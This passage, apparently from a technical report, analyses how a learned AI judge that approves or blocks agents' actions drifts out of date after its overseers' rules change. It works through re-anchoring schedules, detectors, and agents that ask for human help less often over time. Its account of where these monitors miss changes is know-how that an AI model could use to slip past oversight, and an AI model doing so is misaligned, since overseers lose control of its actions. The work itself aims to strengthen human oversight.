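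L(r) = −Σ γ^(T − t_i − 1) · log σ(r(x_i, a_i) − r(x_i, b_i))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The logarithm applies to the predicted chance that the rater prefers a_i, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast old comparisons lose weight. At γ = 0.95 the weight halves about every 13.5 time steps. At γ = 1 this is ordinary training.

Their full method is a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It replaces r(x, a) with τ · log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)). Here π(a|x) is the probability that the language model gives to answer a, π_ref is a fixed reference model, and τ controls how strongly training holds π close to π_ref. The loss for this method, called non-stationary DPO, is then

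L(π) = −Σ γ^(T − t_i − 1) · log σ(τ log[π(a_i|x_i)/π_ref(a_i|x_i)] − τ log[π(b_i|x_i)/π_ref(b_i|x_i)])

One experiment with Llama-2-7B simulated drift by shifting survey answers over 100 time steps from typical American opinions to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. Non-stationary DPO predicted more than 60% of the final preferences correctly, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the date to each prompt barely helped. In a smaller synthetic test, training on a sliding window of recent comparisons ended up about as accurate as non-stationary DPO but took longer.

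In other experiments, the preferences switched abruptly from those of one scoring model to those of another. Discounting's advantage reached 20 percentage points when most comparisons reversed shortly before the present. But on one dataset, the two methods did about equally well when 70% or fewer reversed. A rule change that reverses 3% of verdicts is far smaller, so these results give little reason to expect discounting to help after an ordinary policy edit. Discounting would also reduce the weight of comparisons about rules that haven't changed. A company that dates each clause can instead discount only the labels that depend on an earlier version of a clause.

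Son and colleagues also prove a bound on the loss in reward, with a learning term and a tracking term that resemble the two parts of the window formula. The bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons, while the bound for standard methods shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2) when preferences are stable. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons instead of four times as many.

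Later work tries to forget more selectively. *PEARL* (2026) studies drift in which only some users change their preferences. In one simulation, the preferences of 75% of users gradually reversed over three rounds. Every method got worse during the change, but PEARL then recovered and finished 3.6 points ahead of a greedy method.

Retraining can also correct old ratings instead of only discounting them. *Flow-Corrected Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Contextual Bandits* (2026) estimates the rate of drift from recent data and uses it to adjust earlier scores. If ratings for one kind of joke have been falling by 0.1 points a month, a rating of 6 from ten months ago counts as a 5. The method also gives older ratings less weight, which limits the error if the estimated trend is wrong. It suits numerical scores under steady drift better than yes-or-no verdicts, and it would temporarily mislead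 a judge if the trend reversed.

### Language models trained on the old rewards

Updating a reward model doesn't change a language model already trained against it. The language model keeps the old standard in its weights until a developer trains it again. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, notes that traditional training from human feedback assumes a single pass over a fixed set of preferences. Developers can't add later changes without rerunning the whole process, which becomes impractical when they need frequent corrections.

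Starting from the existing model is cheaper, but the old standard can survive the update. Training from human feedback usually maximises the reward minus a penalty, with strength τ, for moving away from a reference model. The best possible result has probabilities proportional to

π_ref(a|x) · e^(r(x, a)/τ)

In the earlier example, raters used to favour answers that end with advice to see a doctor. Suppose the existing model adds this advice 99% of the time, and the developer uses that model as the reference. The new reward model scores answers without the advice 0.3 points higher, and τ is 0.1. The odds in favour of the advice fall from 99 to 1 to about 5 to 1, so even a perfectly trained model would add it 83% of the time. The model would leave the advice out more often than not only if the difference in reward were more than 0.46. The developer could use a reference model from before the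 old preference training, but would then have to repeat any other training done since then.

The old habit also makes new comparisons less informative. If 99% of the model's answers contain the advice, only about 2% of random pairs have one answer with it and one without. Raters can't express the new preference on the other 98%, so the developer has to write or prompt for answers without the advice and add them to the comparisons.

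## How often to check the judge against human decisions

Each re-anchoring takes experts' time for labeling and engineers' time for training and testing. Re-anchoring less often saves that time but leaves outdated judgments in force for longer. A company can re-anchor on fixed dates, wait for a trigger, or rely on a small, steady supply of human labels.

| Schedule | How it works | Suits | Main weakness |
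|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed calendar | The company re-anchors every few months, whatever the data show | Slow drift that sets off no alarm | A change just after one date stays uncorrected until the next |
| Trigger | The company re-anchors when overseers announce a change or a detector raises an alarm | Dated edits to the rules | Nothing happens if nobody announces the change and no detector picks it up |
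| Constant trickle | Overseers label a few randomly chosen cases every day | Large changes that nobody announced | Small changes take a long time to show up, and the cost continues when nothing changes |

### The interval for steady drift

Suppose the standard drifts steadily. Right after a re-anchoring, stale judgments cost nothing, and the monthly loss then grows by a dollars each month. After t months the company is losing money at a rate of at dollars a month, so an interval of T months costs it aT²/2 in total. If each re-anchoring costs K, the average cost per month is

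K/T + aT/2

Setting the derivative to zero gives the cheapest interval:

−K/T² + a/2 = 0

T* = √(2K/a)

In the running example, the judge rules on 100,000 actions a month. Suppose re-anchoring costs $6,000, each month brings 200 more wrong decisions than the month before, and each wrong decision costs $5. Then a is $1,000 and T* is √12, or about 3.5 months.

| Interval | Re-anchoring, per month | Stale judgments, per month | Total |
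|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $6,000 | $500 | $6,500 |
| 2 months | $3,000 | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| 3.5 months | $1,714 | $1,750 | $3,464 |
| 6 months | $1,000 | $3,000 | $4,000 |
| 12 months | $500 | $6,000 | $6,500 |

An interval twice or half the ideal length costs only 25% more than the ideal. Because T* depends on the square root of a, a company would have to misjudge the rate of drift by a factor of four to choose an interval that far off. This tolerance is useful because nobody has measured a decay rate for this kind of judge.

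After 3.5 months of such drift, disagreement with the overseers has risen only from 4% to 4.7%. By the earlier audit formula, a company would need about 9,200 labels to detect that rise reliably. A fixed schedule therefore corrects slow drift only if the company re-anchors the judge on each scheduled date, without waiting for an alarm.

### Abrupt changes that nobody announces

Now suppose that the standard changes abruptly λ times a month on average, and that each change costs c dollars a month until the next re-anchoring. If a change is equally likely at any time, it lasts for half an interval on average. The average cost per month and the best interval are then

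K/T + λcT/2

T* = √(2K/(λc))

A change that reverses 3% of verdicts causes 3,000 wrong decisions a month, which cost $15,000. With one such change a year, λ is 1/12 and λc is $1,250, so T* is √9.6, or about 3.1 months. If the company faces both this risk and the steady drift, the two losses are added together and the best interval falls to √(12,000/2,250), or about 2.3 months.

Separating checking from repairing can save money. Suppose an audit of 600 cases costs $1,800 ($3 a label), and the company pays for a repair only when the audit finds a fault. The company needs one repair a year however often it checks, so the best interval depends on the cost of the audit but not of repairs, and it shortens to about 1.7 months.

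### When a check misses the fault

The main assumption behind these formulas is that every check finds the fault and repairs it completely. They also assume that repairs take no time and that all errors are equally harmful, which poorly describes irreversible actions such as deleting the only copy of a file.

Suppose instead that each check finds an abrupt change with probability d, independently of the other checks. The company then needs 1/d checks on average, and the expected delay rises from T/2 to

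T · (1/d − 1/2)

The 600-case audit detects a change that reverses 3% of verdicts about 94% of the time, so missed detections hardly lengthen the delay. But it raises an alarm only about 13% of the time when overseers reverse a rule that covers 0.5% of actions. With audits every 3.1 months, that fault would go undetected for about 22 months on average. If the auditors haven't adopted a new reading of a rule, every audit misses the change, so auditing more often doesn't help.

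The same expression applies to steady drift if d is the share of accumulated errors that each re-anchoring removes. The earlier experiment with GPT-4's suggestions suggested that reviewers who see an outdated judge's verdicts might correct between a fifth and a third of its stale judgments. If they correct a quarter, the average loss for a given interval is seven times as high as with complete repair. The best interval drops from 3.5 to 1.3 months, and the lowest monthly cost rises from about $3,460 to $9,170. Hiding the judge's verdicts from the reviewers would almost certainly be cheaper.

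Even a good check needs time to gather evidence. *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (2026) proves that each change therefore causes some unavoidable loss. If the change has size Δ and the measurements have variance σ², a learner that rarely raises false alarms needs at least on the order of (σ²/Δ²) · log N observations to adapt, where N is the total number of observations. The paper measures loss as squared error, so a smaller change causes less loss per observation but takes longer to detect, and the two effects cancel out. In the running example, loss is proportional to the size of the change, not to its square. A change half as large takes about four times as many labels to detect and causes half as much loss per month, so it causes roughly twice as much total loss before anyone notices it.

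### Changes announced in advance

If the overseers announce the $15,000-a-month change, waiting until the next scheduled date to deal with it would cost about $23,000 on average, nearly four times the price of a re-anchoring. The delay would cost $500 a day, so re-anchoring pays for itself in 12 days.

If labelling, training and testing take three weeks, the company should start at least three weeks before the rule takes effect, as YouTube did before it tightened its rules in 2019. Starting on the day of the change would cost $10,500 in stale judgments. The updated judge should take over only when the rule takes effect, because until then its verdicts on the changed cases are wrong.

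A small announced change can wait until the next scheduled re-anchoring. If the change costs the company $1,000 a month and that re-anchoring is two months away, waiting costs $2,000, compared with $6,000 for a separate re-anchoring.

### A constant trickle of labels

At $3 a label, having overseers label 20 random cases a day costs about $1,800 a month, while re-anchoring every 3.1 months costs about $1,940 a month. With DDM, the detector that tracks a running error rate, daily labeling reveals the 3% change after roughly 800 labels, or 40 days, compared with an average wait of 47 days for the next scheduled re-anchoring. The two schedules are therefore about equally fast for moderate changes, but with daily labeling the company still has to pay for the repair after an alarm.

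The trickle detects large changes much sooner. If the overseers reverse 20% of verdicts, DDM needs only about 60 new labels, or three days' worth. The labels are also dated, which helps the company work out when a change began.

*Bandits for Online Calibration* describes a system at Meta that combines the outputs of several risk models into one score, which ranks the posts they flag for human review. The models' relative reliability changes with violation trends, so the system continuously adjusts how much each one counts. The paper reports a 13% gain on Meta's main measure of moderation effectiveness. A system that learned only from reviews of flagged posts couldn't replace random audits.

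### What studies of retraining costs found

The formulas above require an estimate of how fast or how often the standard changes. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) instead tries to learn good retraining times from past data. Its algorithm, CARA, weighs the cost of retraining against a staleness cost. To calculate the staleness cost, CARA counts the old model's errors on new labelled data and weights each error by its similarity to the questions users now ask. It then subtracts the same figure for the model's training data, so that a model doesn't look stale just because users have started to ask harder questions.

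Their example is a property firm whose customers ask only about mansions. If prices change only for studio apartments, retraining the firm's price model isn't worth the money. Weighting rule changes by how often they affect agents' proposals would similarly let a company ignore a change about actions its agents never propose. But agents may have stopped proposing an action because the judge always blocked it. If the rule against that action were then loosened, the weighting would make the judge look less stale than it is.

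One version of CARA retrains when the staleness cost passes a threshold, another when the total staleness cost since the last retraining passes one, and a third at regular intervals. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis tested them on three synthetic and three real datasets, using early data to choose the thresholds and intervals. The table shows how much more each method cost on the real datasets than the best schedule in hindsight, averaged over a range of retraining costs. ADWIN is the detector that drops old results when the average changes.

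| Dataset | CARA, threshold | CARA, regular intervals | ADWIN | DDM | Never retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 8% | 64% | 286% | 157% | 17% |
| Flight delays | 6% | 5% | 86% | 100% | 141% |
| Forest cover | 26% | 38% | 74% | 57% | 189% |

Retraining at regular intervals did as well as any method on flight delays but badly on electricity prices, where even a model that was never retrained cost far less than one retrained on the signal of either detector. The detectors trigger retraining whenever they find a change, regardless of what retraining costs.

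The averages don't support the further claim in the paper's summary that CARA was more accurate than the detectors on real data. On the forest cover data, ADWIN retrained 43 times and was 80% accurate, while the three versions of CARA retrained 17 or 18 times and were 66–70% accurate. Using CARA there saved money but led to more errors, which is sensible only if the price put on an error is right.

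Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, use a simpler objective. If retraining costs c, each error costs e and the model makes N predictions per period, the total cost is

e · N · (α · number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in each period), with α = c/(eN)

In the running example, α is 6,000/500,000, or 0.012, so one re-anchoring costs as much as getting 1.2% of a month's verdicts wrong.

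They also prove a limit on how many retrainings can be worthwhile. Let L be the largest difference in error rate, on the same data, between models trained one period apart. Over H periods, the best schedule includes at most

H − √(α/L)

retrainings. With H = 12 months and the steady drift of 0.2 percentage points a month, that is 12 − √(0.012/0.002), or about 9.6. The square-root formula recommends three or four a year, so the limit is a loose guide here. It is most useful when it falls below one, because then the company shouldn't retrain at all.

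The method forecasts the error rates of the current model and of models not yet trained, using a simple regression on each model's age and measures of how the data have shifted. It also estimates how uncertain the forecasts are. It retrains if the 95th percentile of the total cost is lower with retraining than without.

Across two synthetic and five real datasets, this method had the lowest cost on all except flight delays, where CARA did slightly better. Compared with the best alternative on each dataset, it reduced cost by 18% on wildlife photographs, 5% on electricity prices, and about 0.1% on online reviews, where the task was to spot illegitimate ones. The reviews dataset is the closest to content moderation, and even a schedule chosen with perfect knowledge of the future would have reduced cost there by only about 1.5% compared with CARA.

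Regol and colleagues found that detectors came closer to the ideal when retraining was cheap. Their low-cost example has an α of 0.1, about eight times the value in the running example, so a company with a similar α may do well enough with a detector. In both studies, however, labelled data arrive every period whether or not the algorithm retrains. A company with a learned judge has to pay overseers for those labels, and the reported savings don't include that expense.

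### Agents that ask for help less and less

Some designs for AI agents let the agent decide when to ask a human for help. It asks when it is unsure, and asks less often as it learns. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, analyse an idealised agent of this kind. Whenever the agent defers, a mentor, who may be a person or a trusted program, chooses the action.

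The agent starts with a list of possible models of the world and a list of possible policies for the mentor, and gives each a probability that it updates as it learns. At each step it does the following:

1. It takes the most probable world-models until together they cover a fixed share β of its belief, such as 95%.
2. It finds the plan with the best expected reward in the worst of these worlds, and calls that reward Y.
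3. It draws one world-model and one mentor policy at random according to its beliefs, and computes the reward X that this mentor would earn in this world.
4. It asks the mentor if X is greater than Y plus a random positive amount, or if Y is zero. Otherwise it follows its own plan.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability one, the agent's expected reward eventually at least matches that of the mentor's policy, and that the probability of the agent asking a question tends to zero. These are long-run results, with no bound on how many questions the agent asks or how soon it catches up. Cohen and Hutter say they would have preferred finite bounds.

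The proof assumes a single mentor policy that is on the agent's list from the start. The mentor can still change standards under this assumption, because a policy maps the whole history so far to a choice. One policy can therefore follow an old standard for a million steps and a new one after that. But the agent learns about the mentor only by asking questions. For the first million steps, a mentor who will switch gives the same answers as one who won't, so the agent can detect the switch only by asking again afterwards. The theorem is about behavior in the limit, so it is consistent with any finite delay before the agent asks.

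The guarantee also concerns reward, not agreement with the mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns twice as much. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, which earns it more reward but would be an error for a learned judge. The agent sees a reward after every step, whereas a judge usually gets no feedback on an approval unless someone checks it.

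Another of their theorems is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to cause an event that has never happened. This gives limited protection after a rule is tightened. If the mentor used to delete old backups, deletion has a precedent, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem does apply if the event is defined more narrowly as deleting a backup after the date of the new rule. But the guaranteed probability of avoiding that event is 1 − (1 − β)/w, where w is the agent's initial belief in a world where deleting backups becomes disastrous on exactly that date. Since w would be tiny, β would have to be extremely close to 1 for the guarantee to be useful.

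The model in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) is closer to a learned judge, because the agent never sees its rewards and learns only from the mentor's answers. The researchers state that the mentor's policy is fixed. They show that, in general, an agent whose rate of questions falls to zero can do arbitrarily badly in the worst case, even if the mentor always avoids catastrophe. The rate can safely fall to zero if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is simple enough to learn. A class is simple enough if it has a finite Littlestone dimension, the measure of difficulty from the apple-tasting problem, or if it has a finite VC dimension, a weaker measure, and the inputs are spread out at random.

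Including the date in the input and treating the new standard as a threshold on the date would not satisfy either condition. Thresholds on a continuous interval have infinite Littlestone dimension, as Plaut and colleagues point out. The VC dimension of these thresholds is finite, but the second condition still fails because dates arrive in order and not at random. The proofs also assume that the mentor's answer in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one, and this stops being true for the changed cases on the day of a rule change.

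### Why the rate of questions needs a minimum

Suppose the agent asks about step t with probability q_t, and the mentor's standard changes after step s. If q_t never exceeds q from then on, the agent waits at least 1/q steps on average before asking its next question. If q_t tends to zero, this average wait grows without limit as s increases, and so does the damage.

For example, if q_t = 1/t, the chance of no question in the m steps after the change is

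(1 − 1/(s+1)) · (1 − 1/(s+2)) · … · (1 − 1/(s+m)) = s/(s+m)

After a million steps, the agent has a 50% chance of not asking at all during the next million, which is ten months of actions in the running example. If q_t = 1/t², the chance that it never asks again after step s is s/(s+1), which is almost 1 when s is a million.

Research on bandit problems supports the same conclusion. In these problems, a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and sees only the reward of the option it chose. Its regret is the reward it loses compared with always choosing the best option. When the averages never change, a good learner's regret grows only as log N over N rounds, because it tries inferior options less and less often. Garivier and Moulines (2008) prove in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* that any learner this efficient has regret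 of at least order N/log N if the averages can change abruptly. Roughly, log N tries in N rounds leave gaps of N/log N rounds, and an option can become the best during a gap without the learner finding out.

Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, calculates what a learner gains by continuing to check. In this model, rewards contain no noise, and one of m inferior options may at some point become better than the current best by a known amount g. If the learner accepts an expected regret of r when nothing changes, the smallest possible worst-case regret after a change is, up to constant factors,

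min{gN, g√(mN) + g²mN/(r + gm)}

With g = 1, a single alternative and 10,000 rounds, a learner that spends nothing on checks can lose all 10,000. Spending 10 reduces the worst loss to about 1,000, and spending 100 reduces it to about 200. Spending more helps little, because the middle term never falls below 100. A judge faces the same problem when a rule is loosened, because its verdicts on other kinds of action don't show that a formerly forbidden one is now allowed.

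A company can calculate a sensible minimum for its own judge or agent. If it needs n labels to detect a typical change, pays p per label and collects M labels a month, its average monthly cost is

pM + λcn/M

and the cheapest rate is

M* = √(λcn/p)

With p = $3, n = 800 and the earlier λc of $1,250, the best rate is about 580 labels a month, or 0.6% of all actions. If such changes come once every ten years instead of once a year, the best rate is still about 180 labels a month. It reaches zero only if λ is zero, meaning the overseers never change their standard.

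The labels have to come from randomly chosen cases, because an agent's confidence doesn't fall when overseers reverse a clear rule.

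## Handling cases while the judge is out of date

Correcting a judge takes about three weeks in the running example, and cases keep arriving in the meantime. The company can postpone the new rule until the judge is ready, or apply it immediately by another method.

| Interim measure | After a tightening | After a loosening |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the date the rule takes effect | Acceptable if the harm can wait | Prolongs a restriction that the overseers no longer want |
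| Send likely changed cases to people | Prevents wrong approvals, but permitted actions have to wait too | Costs little in waiting, because the judge would have blocked these actions anyway |
| Move the decision threshold | Works if the rule is the same but stricter | Works if the rule is the same but more lenient |
| Switch off automatic action for the affected rule | Means stopping automatic approvals, so people have to decide | Quick and simple if a few wrong approvals do little harm |
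| Run the old and new judges together and refer disagreements to people | Useful if the new judge is good enough to find the changed cases | The same |

Companies usually delay enforcement when a rule change is planned. According to Meta's *Case regarding the support of Abdullah Ӧcalan, founder of the PKK*, the company trains its reviewers over two weeks before it publishes a changed rule and begins to enforce it. The old judge's verdicts stay correct during a delay because the old rule still applies, but the delay doesn't reduce the harm. If a new rule would ban 3,000 actions a month, postponing it for three weeks lets about 2,100 of them go ahead, though none are counted as errors.

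Postponing a looser rule causes a different harm, because posts the rule would allow can still be removed. The Oversight Board's *Öcalan's isolation*, a 2021 decision by the independent body that reviews some of Meta's moderation, describes an accidental delay of this kind. In 2017 Facebook wrote guidance that let users discuss the prison conditions of people it classes as dangerous. It failed to copy the guidance into a new review system in 2018, and most reviewers apparently worked without it for three years. Facebook found the mistake only because a user appealed to the Board over a removed post about Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party. It restored the post in April 2021, but in August it was still training reviewers on the recovered guidance. A temporary instruction to leave up posts about prison conditions would have been better than waiting for the full training.

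Switching off automatic action is easiest when a company repeals a whole rule and the judge has a separate output for each rule. If the company only loosens a rule, switching it off involves a trade-off. Suppose a rule causes 4,000 blocks a month and a new exception permits 3,000 of them. Switching off the rule replaces 3,000 wrong blocks with 1,000 wrong approvals, which is worthwhile for mild spam but not for deleted backups.

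### Sending likely changed cases to people

Suppose the company can flag 6% of actions and be sure that these include the 3% whose verdict changed. It might flag actions that match a keyword search, or those on which the old judge and a draft of the new one disagree.

| Cases sent to people | Decisions a month | Hours, at two minutes each | Stale judgments left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 3,000 |
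| The flagged 6%, including every changed case | 6,000 | 200 | 0 |
| The flagged 6%, missing a fifth of changed cases | 6,000 | 200 | 600 |
| Everything | 100,000 | about 3,300 | 0 |

If the flag misses a fifth of the changed cases, 420 stale judgments get through in three weeks. Only 600 of the 94,000 unflagged actions are changed cases, so a reviewer trying to catch them by hand would have to check about 157 actions, more than five hours' work, to find one. It takes less work to check a random sample of 500 unflagged actions, which should turn up about three changed cases, and widen the flag if those cases have something in common.

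Reviewers also make mistakes, especially with a rule they have just learned. If they get 10% of the flagged cases wrong and the flag misses a fifth of the changed cases, the company makes about 5,050 errors a month. That is fewer than the 7,000 it would make without review, but more than the 4,000 it made before the rule changed.

Whether review is worth the money depends on how much harm an error does. At the earlier price of $3 a decision, reviewing 6,000 decisions costs $18,000 a month. If each error costs $5, correcting 2,400 stale judgments saves only $12,000, even with perfect reviewers. Review pays for itself only if an error costs more than $7.50, so the company might have people review only the flagged deletions and payments and accept the cheaper mistakes until the judge is updated. Review is worth more if the decisions also serve as training labels, but then reviewers must decide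 without seeing the old judge's verdict.

After a rule is loosened, the company can review all 10,000 blocks in about 330 hours a month. The blocks include every changed case, so the company doesn't need a flag.

### Moving the threshold

A company can make a judge stricter or more lenient in minutes by changing the score at which it blocks a case. This helps only if the rule changed in degree. When LinkedIn stopped treating cryptocurrency advertisements as spam, a judge that scored them at 0.99 would have needed a threshold above 0.99 to let them through. That threshold would also have let through nearly everything else.

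Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, tested changes in how strict a rule is. Human annotators, working from labels suggested by a language model, sorted users' prompts into five levels of severity. The strict rule allowed only the lowest level, the moderate rule allowed the two lowest, and the loose rule allowed the three lowest. The researchers chose a new threshold for each rule using a separate set of labelled cases.

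| Judge | F1, strict rule | F1, moderate rule | F1, loose rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, trained to separate safe from unsafe | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
| FlexGuard, trained to score severity from 0 to 100 | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |

Part of Qwen3Guard's decline comes from the mix of cases, since half break the strict rule and only a quarter break the loose one. If a judge caught 83% of forbidden prompts and wrongly flagged 17% of allowed ones under both rules, its F1 score would still drop from 83 under the strict rule to about 71 under the loose one.

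FlexGuard judged the same mix and lost much less, so the kind of score matters too. A judge trained on yes-or-no labels learns how likely a prompt is to be forbidden, and it can assign the same probability to a mild violation and an extreme one. Raising its threshold then stops it from flagging doubtful cases instead of mild ones. FlexGuard had an advantage in this comparison, however, because Ding and colleagues used the same severity levels to train it and to build the test.

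### Learning to defer

In learning to defer, a system learns both to give verdicts and to decide which cases to hand to an expert. Let y be the right verdict on case x and m the expert's answer. The system makes the fewest errors if it defers whenever

P(m = y | x) ≥ max_y P(y | x)

The left side is the chance that the expert is right, and the right side is the chance that the system's most likely verdict is right.

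An outdated judge's confidence doesn't fall after a rule change, so it overstates the judge's chance of being right, and the company has to supply a better estimate. If the correct answer has changed in a share p of flagged cases, and the judge is right in about 96% of the rest, its chance of being right is 0.96(1 − p). A reviewer who is right 90% of the time does better whenever p is above about 6%. Even a flag that catches mostly unchanged cases can therefore improve accuracy, and it is the cost of reviewers' time that limits how many cases to refer.

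*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* studies what happens when the expert's accuracy changes during a session. Its main system keeps a running summary of past cases and of whether the expert's checked answers were right, and uses it to decide when to defer to the expert. The baseline does not take time into account. In the test on hateful tweets, the simulated expert's accuracy followed one of three patterns.

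| Expert's accuracy over ten tweets | Correct verdicts, ignoring time | Correct verdicts, tracking the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Steady decline | 90.70% | 92.05% |
| Warm-up, then fatigue | 91.14% | 92.48% |
| Improvement with practice | 93.03% | 93.90% |

A test on photographs used the accuracy patterns of three real annotators. For one whose accuracy fell sharply late in the session, tracking raised the share of correct verdicts from 90.4% to 93.7%. With the annotators' actual answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the smallest could be due to chance.

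Most of the gain came from patterns the system had learned in training. Without any feedback on the expert's answers, it still reached 93.3% for the annotator whose accuracy collapsed. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the usual pattern, but in a test of temporary lapses it still added at most about 0.6 points for that annotator. Such a system could help a company whose reviewers tire every afternoon, but a rule change happens once, so the system has no pattern to learn from earlier sessions.

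The study also assumes that the right verdict on each case never changes, which is false after a rule change. If the company kept checking reviewers against old labels, a reviewer who applied the new rule perfectly to the 6,000 flagged actions would appear wrong on the 2,400 whose verdicts changed. The system would then send that reviewer fewer cases when it should send more.

A tired reviewer makes mistakes on many kinds of cases and improves after a rest, while a reviewer applying a new rule differs from the old labels mainly on the cases the rule covers and still does so the next morning. These patterns can overlap, since fatigue may affect hard cases most and rule changes often concern hard cases, and a reviewer can be tired while applying a new rule. Reviewers new to a rule probably improve with practice, as in the third row of the table, so the company should measure their accuracy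 against verdicts from the people who wrote the rule.

### Starting with strict rules

OpenAI often launches a new model under stricter policies than it expects to keep, then adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. Similarly, a company that tightens a rule can block every flagged action until the new judge is ready. In the running example, this prevents 2,400 wrong approvals and causes 3,600 wrong blocks a month. It needs no reviewers, and it is the better choice if a wrong approval does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a wrong block.

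Wrongly blocked requests are the main drawback of a strict default, and OpenAI's announcement gives no figure for them. A strict default also provides little evidence about whether the blocked requests would have caused harm, since nobody carried them out. Some users give up instead of appealing, so the company needs to audit a sample of blocks to decide when to relax the rule.

If the company can undo an action, it can let the action proceed and review it afterwards. OpenAI sometimes lets its slower judge check content after the user has received a response, and intervenes if the judge finds a problem. An agent could likewise go ahead with a flagged calendar change while a person reviews it, but should wait for the reviewer's answer before deleting the only copy of a file.

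### Decisions already made

A corrected judge handles new cases properly but leaves its old decisions in place, some of which matter more than others. A ban made under the old rule keeps affecting the banned user for as long as it lasts, whereas removing a comment from a two-year-old argument has almost no further effect.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission faces a similar choice when it changes the recommended punishment for a crime. Amended guidelines generally apply only to future cases. Its *Issue for Comment on Retroactivity Criteria* (2024) lists three factors the Commission typically considers before extending an amendment to people already sentenced: the purpose of the amendment, how much it changes the recommended sentence, and how difficult it would be to apply to old cases.

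The same factors work reasonably well for a learned judge's past decisions. Overseers have a strong reason to reopen decisions made under a rule they repealed because it was a mistake from the start, and a weaker one if the rule suited an emergency that has since ended. The size of the change also matters, since reversing a lifetime ban changes more than restoring a comment. The difficulty of reopening decisions depends mostly on records. In the Öcalan case, Facebook told the Oversight Board that it was "not technically feasible" to count the posts removed while the guidance was missing. A company that records the clause behind each block can at least list the decisions to review.

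To choose an order, the company can estimate for each group of decisions

priority = chance that the outcome changes × harm still to come ÷ review time

Suppose a review of a ban takes 20 minutes and has a 30% chance of ending a harm worth $50. A review of a removed post takes two minutes and has a 90% chance of ending a harm worth $1. The bans come first because reviewing them ends an average of $0.75 of harm per minute, compared with $0.45 for removed posts, even though most of the bans will be upheld.

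A strict order of priority can leave some cases waiting forever. In another Oversight Board case, Meta had wrongly removed a post that reported on a terrorist organisation. The post entered a queue for checking possible mistakes. Nobody looked at it there, because it had low priority and the queue had fewer than 50 Urdu-speaking reviewers. Reserving some review time for the oldest cases in each language would prevent this.

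Waiting for appeals misses many of the people affected. McConnell writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that users whose accounts Meta has disabled are often unable to appeal. Meta announced in December 2025 that it would continue reviewing banned accounts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, partly to avoid enforcing "policies that no longer exist". A review the company starts itself can reach people who never appealed. Meta didn't say how many bans it expected to lift or which it would check first.

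YouTube relies on banned creators to seek reinstatement. CBS News quotes a letter in which lawyers for YouTube's parent company, Alphabet, promised a chance to return for creators banned under COVID-19 and election rules that had since lapsed. YouTube judges an appeal by the rules in force when the creator appeals and restores the old channel if the appeal succeeds, but creators can appeal only within a year of the ban. After that, some may apply for a new channel, which starts without their subscribers or videos. Two creators banned under the same repealed rule could get very different remedies because one was banned a few months earlier. YouTube also gives new channels to people who broke rules that still exist. A fresh start makes sense for them, but someone whose only offences were under a repealed rule has a better claim to the old channel.

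Decisions can be reopened without reversing them all at once. When the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2014) applied one amendment to existing prisoners, it allowed no releases before November 2015, so that prisoners could attend re-entry programmes and the agencies supervising them could prepare. Courts also had to consider public safety in each case. A platform might similarly restore accounts in batches and check whether each account also broke a rule that still applies.

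After a rule is tightened, the old approvals to reopen are those that still have effects. If an agent received standing access to a customer database under the old rule, the company should review that access. If the agent read one record last year and kept no copy, there is nothing left to correct. A platform can take down an old post that the new rule forbids, as YouTube did in 2019, but it would be unfair to penalise the user for posting something the rules allowed at the time.

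Reversed decisions should also change the training data. The Oversight Board recommended that Facebook remove the errors caused by the missing guidance from its classifiers' training data where necessary. Meta declined, saying that its systems learn from reviewers' answers to a fixed set of questions and that the guidance was only supplementary material. This reasoning is doubtful because a reviewer who doesn't know that users may discuss prison conditions is more likely to answer that a post supports a dangerous person, and a classifier trained on that answer learns the same mistake.

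## Expiry by date and by disuse: sunset clauses and desuetude

Companies often keep past rulings on file and reuse them, and some of these rulings become outdated without anyone noticing. In law, an old rule can end without an ordinary repeal in two ways. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Under the doctrine of desuetude, a law loses its force through long disuse, even though it remains in the statute book.

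### Sunset reviews in Texas

Texas passed its sunset law in 1977, becoming the second American state to set up such a system. According to the Texas Comptroller, states typically passed these laws in response to rising government budgets. Under the Texas law, most state agencies cease to exist on a set date unless the Legislature passes a bill to continue them, usually for another 12 years.

The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) describes the steps:

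1. The agency submits a report on its own work and problems.
2. The commission's staff ask whether the state still needs the agency, examine how well it works, and publish recommendations.
3. The commission, which has ten legislators and two members of the public, holds a hearing and votes on what to recommend.
4. The Legislature passes a bill to continue the agency, often with changes, or lets the date pass.
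5. An agency that lapses has up to a year to wind down, unless another agency takes over its work.

The schedule staggers 134 reviews over 12 years. Each two-year cycle has between 10 and 34 reviews, with an average of 22. Related agencies often come up for review at the same time. For example, the boards that license nurses, dentists, pharmacists and many other professions all have reviews in 2033.

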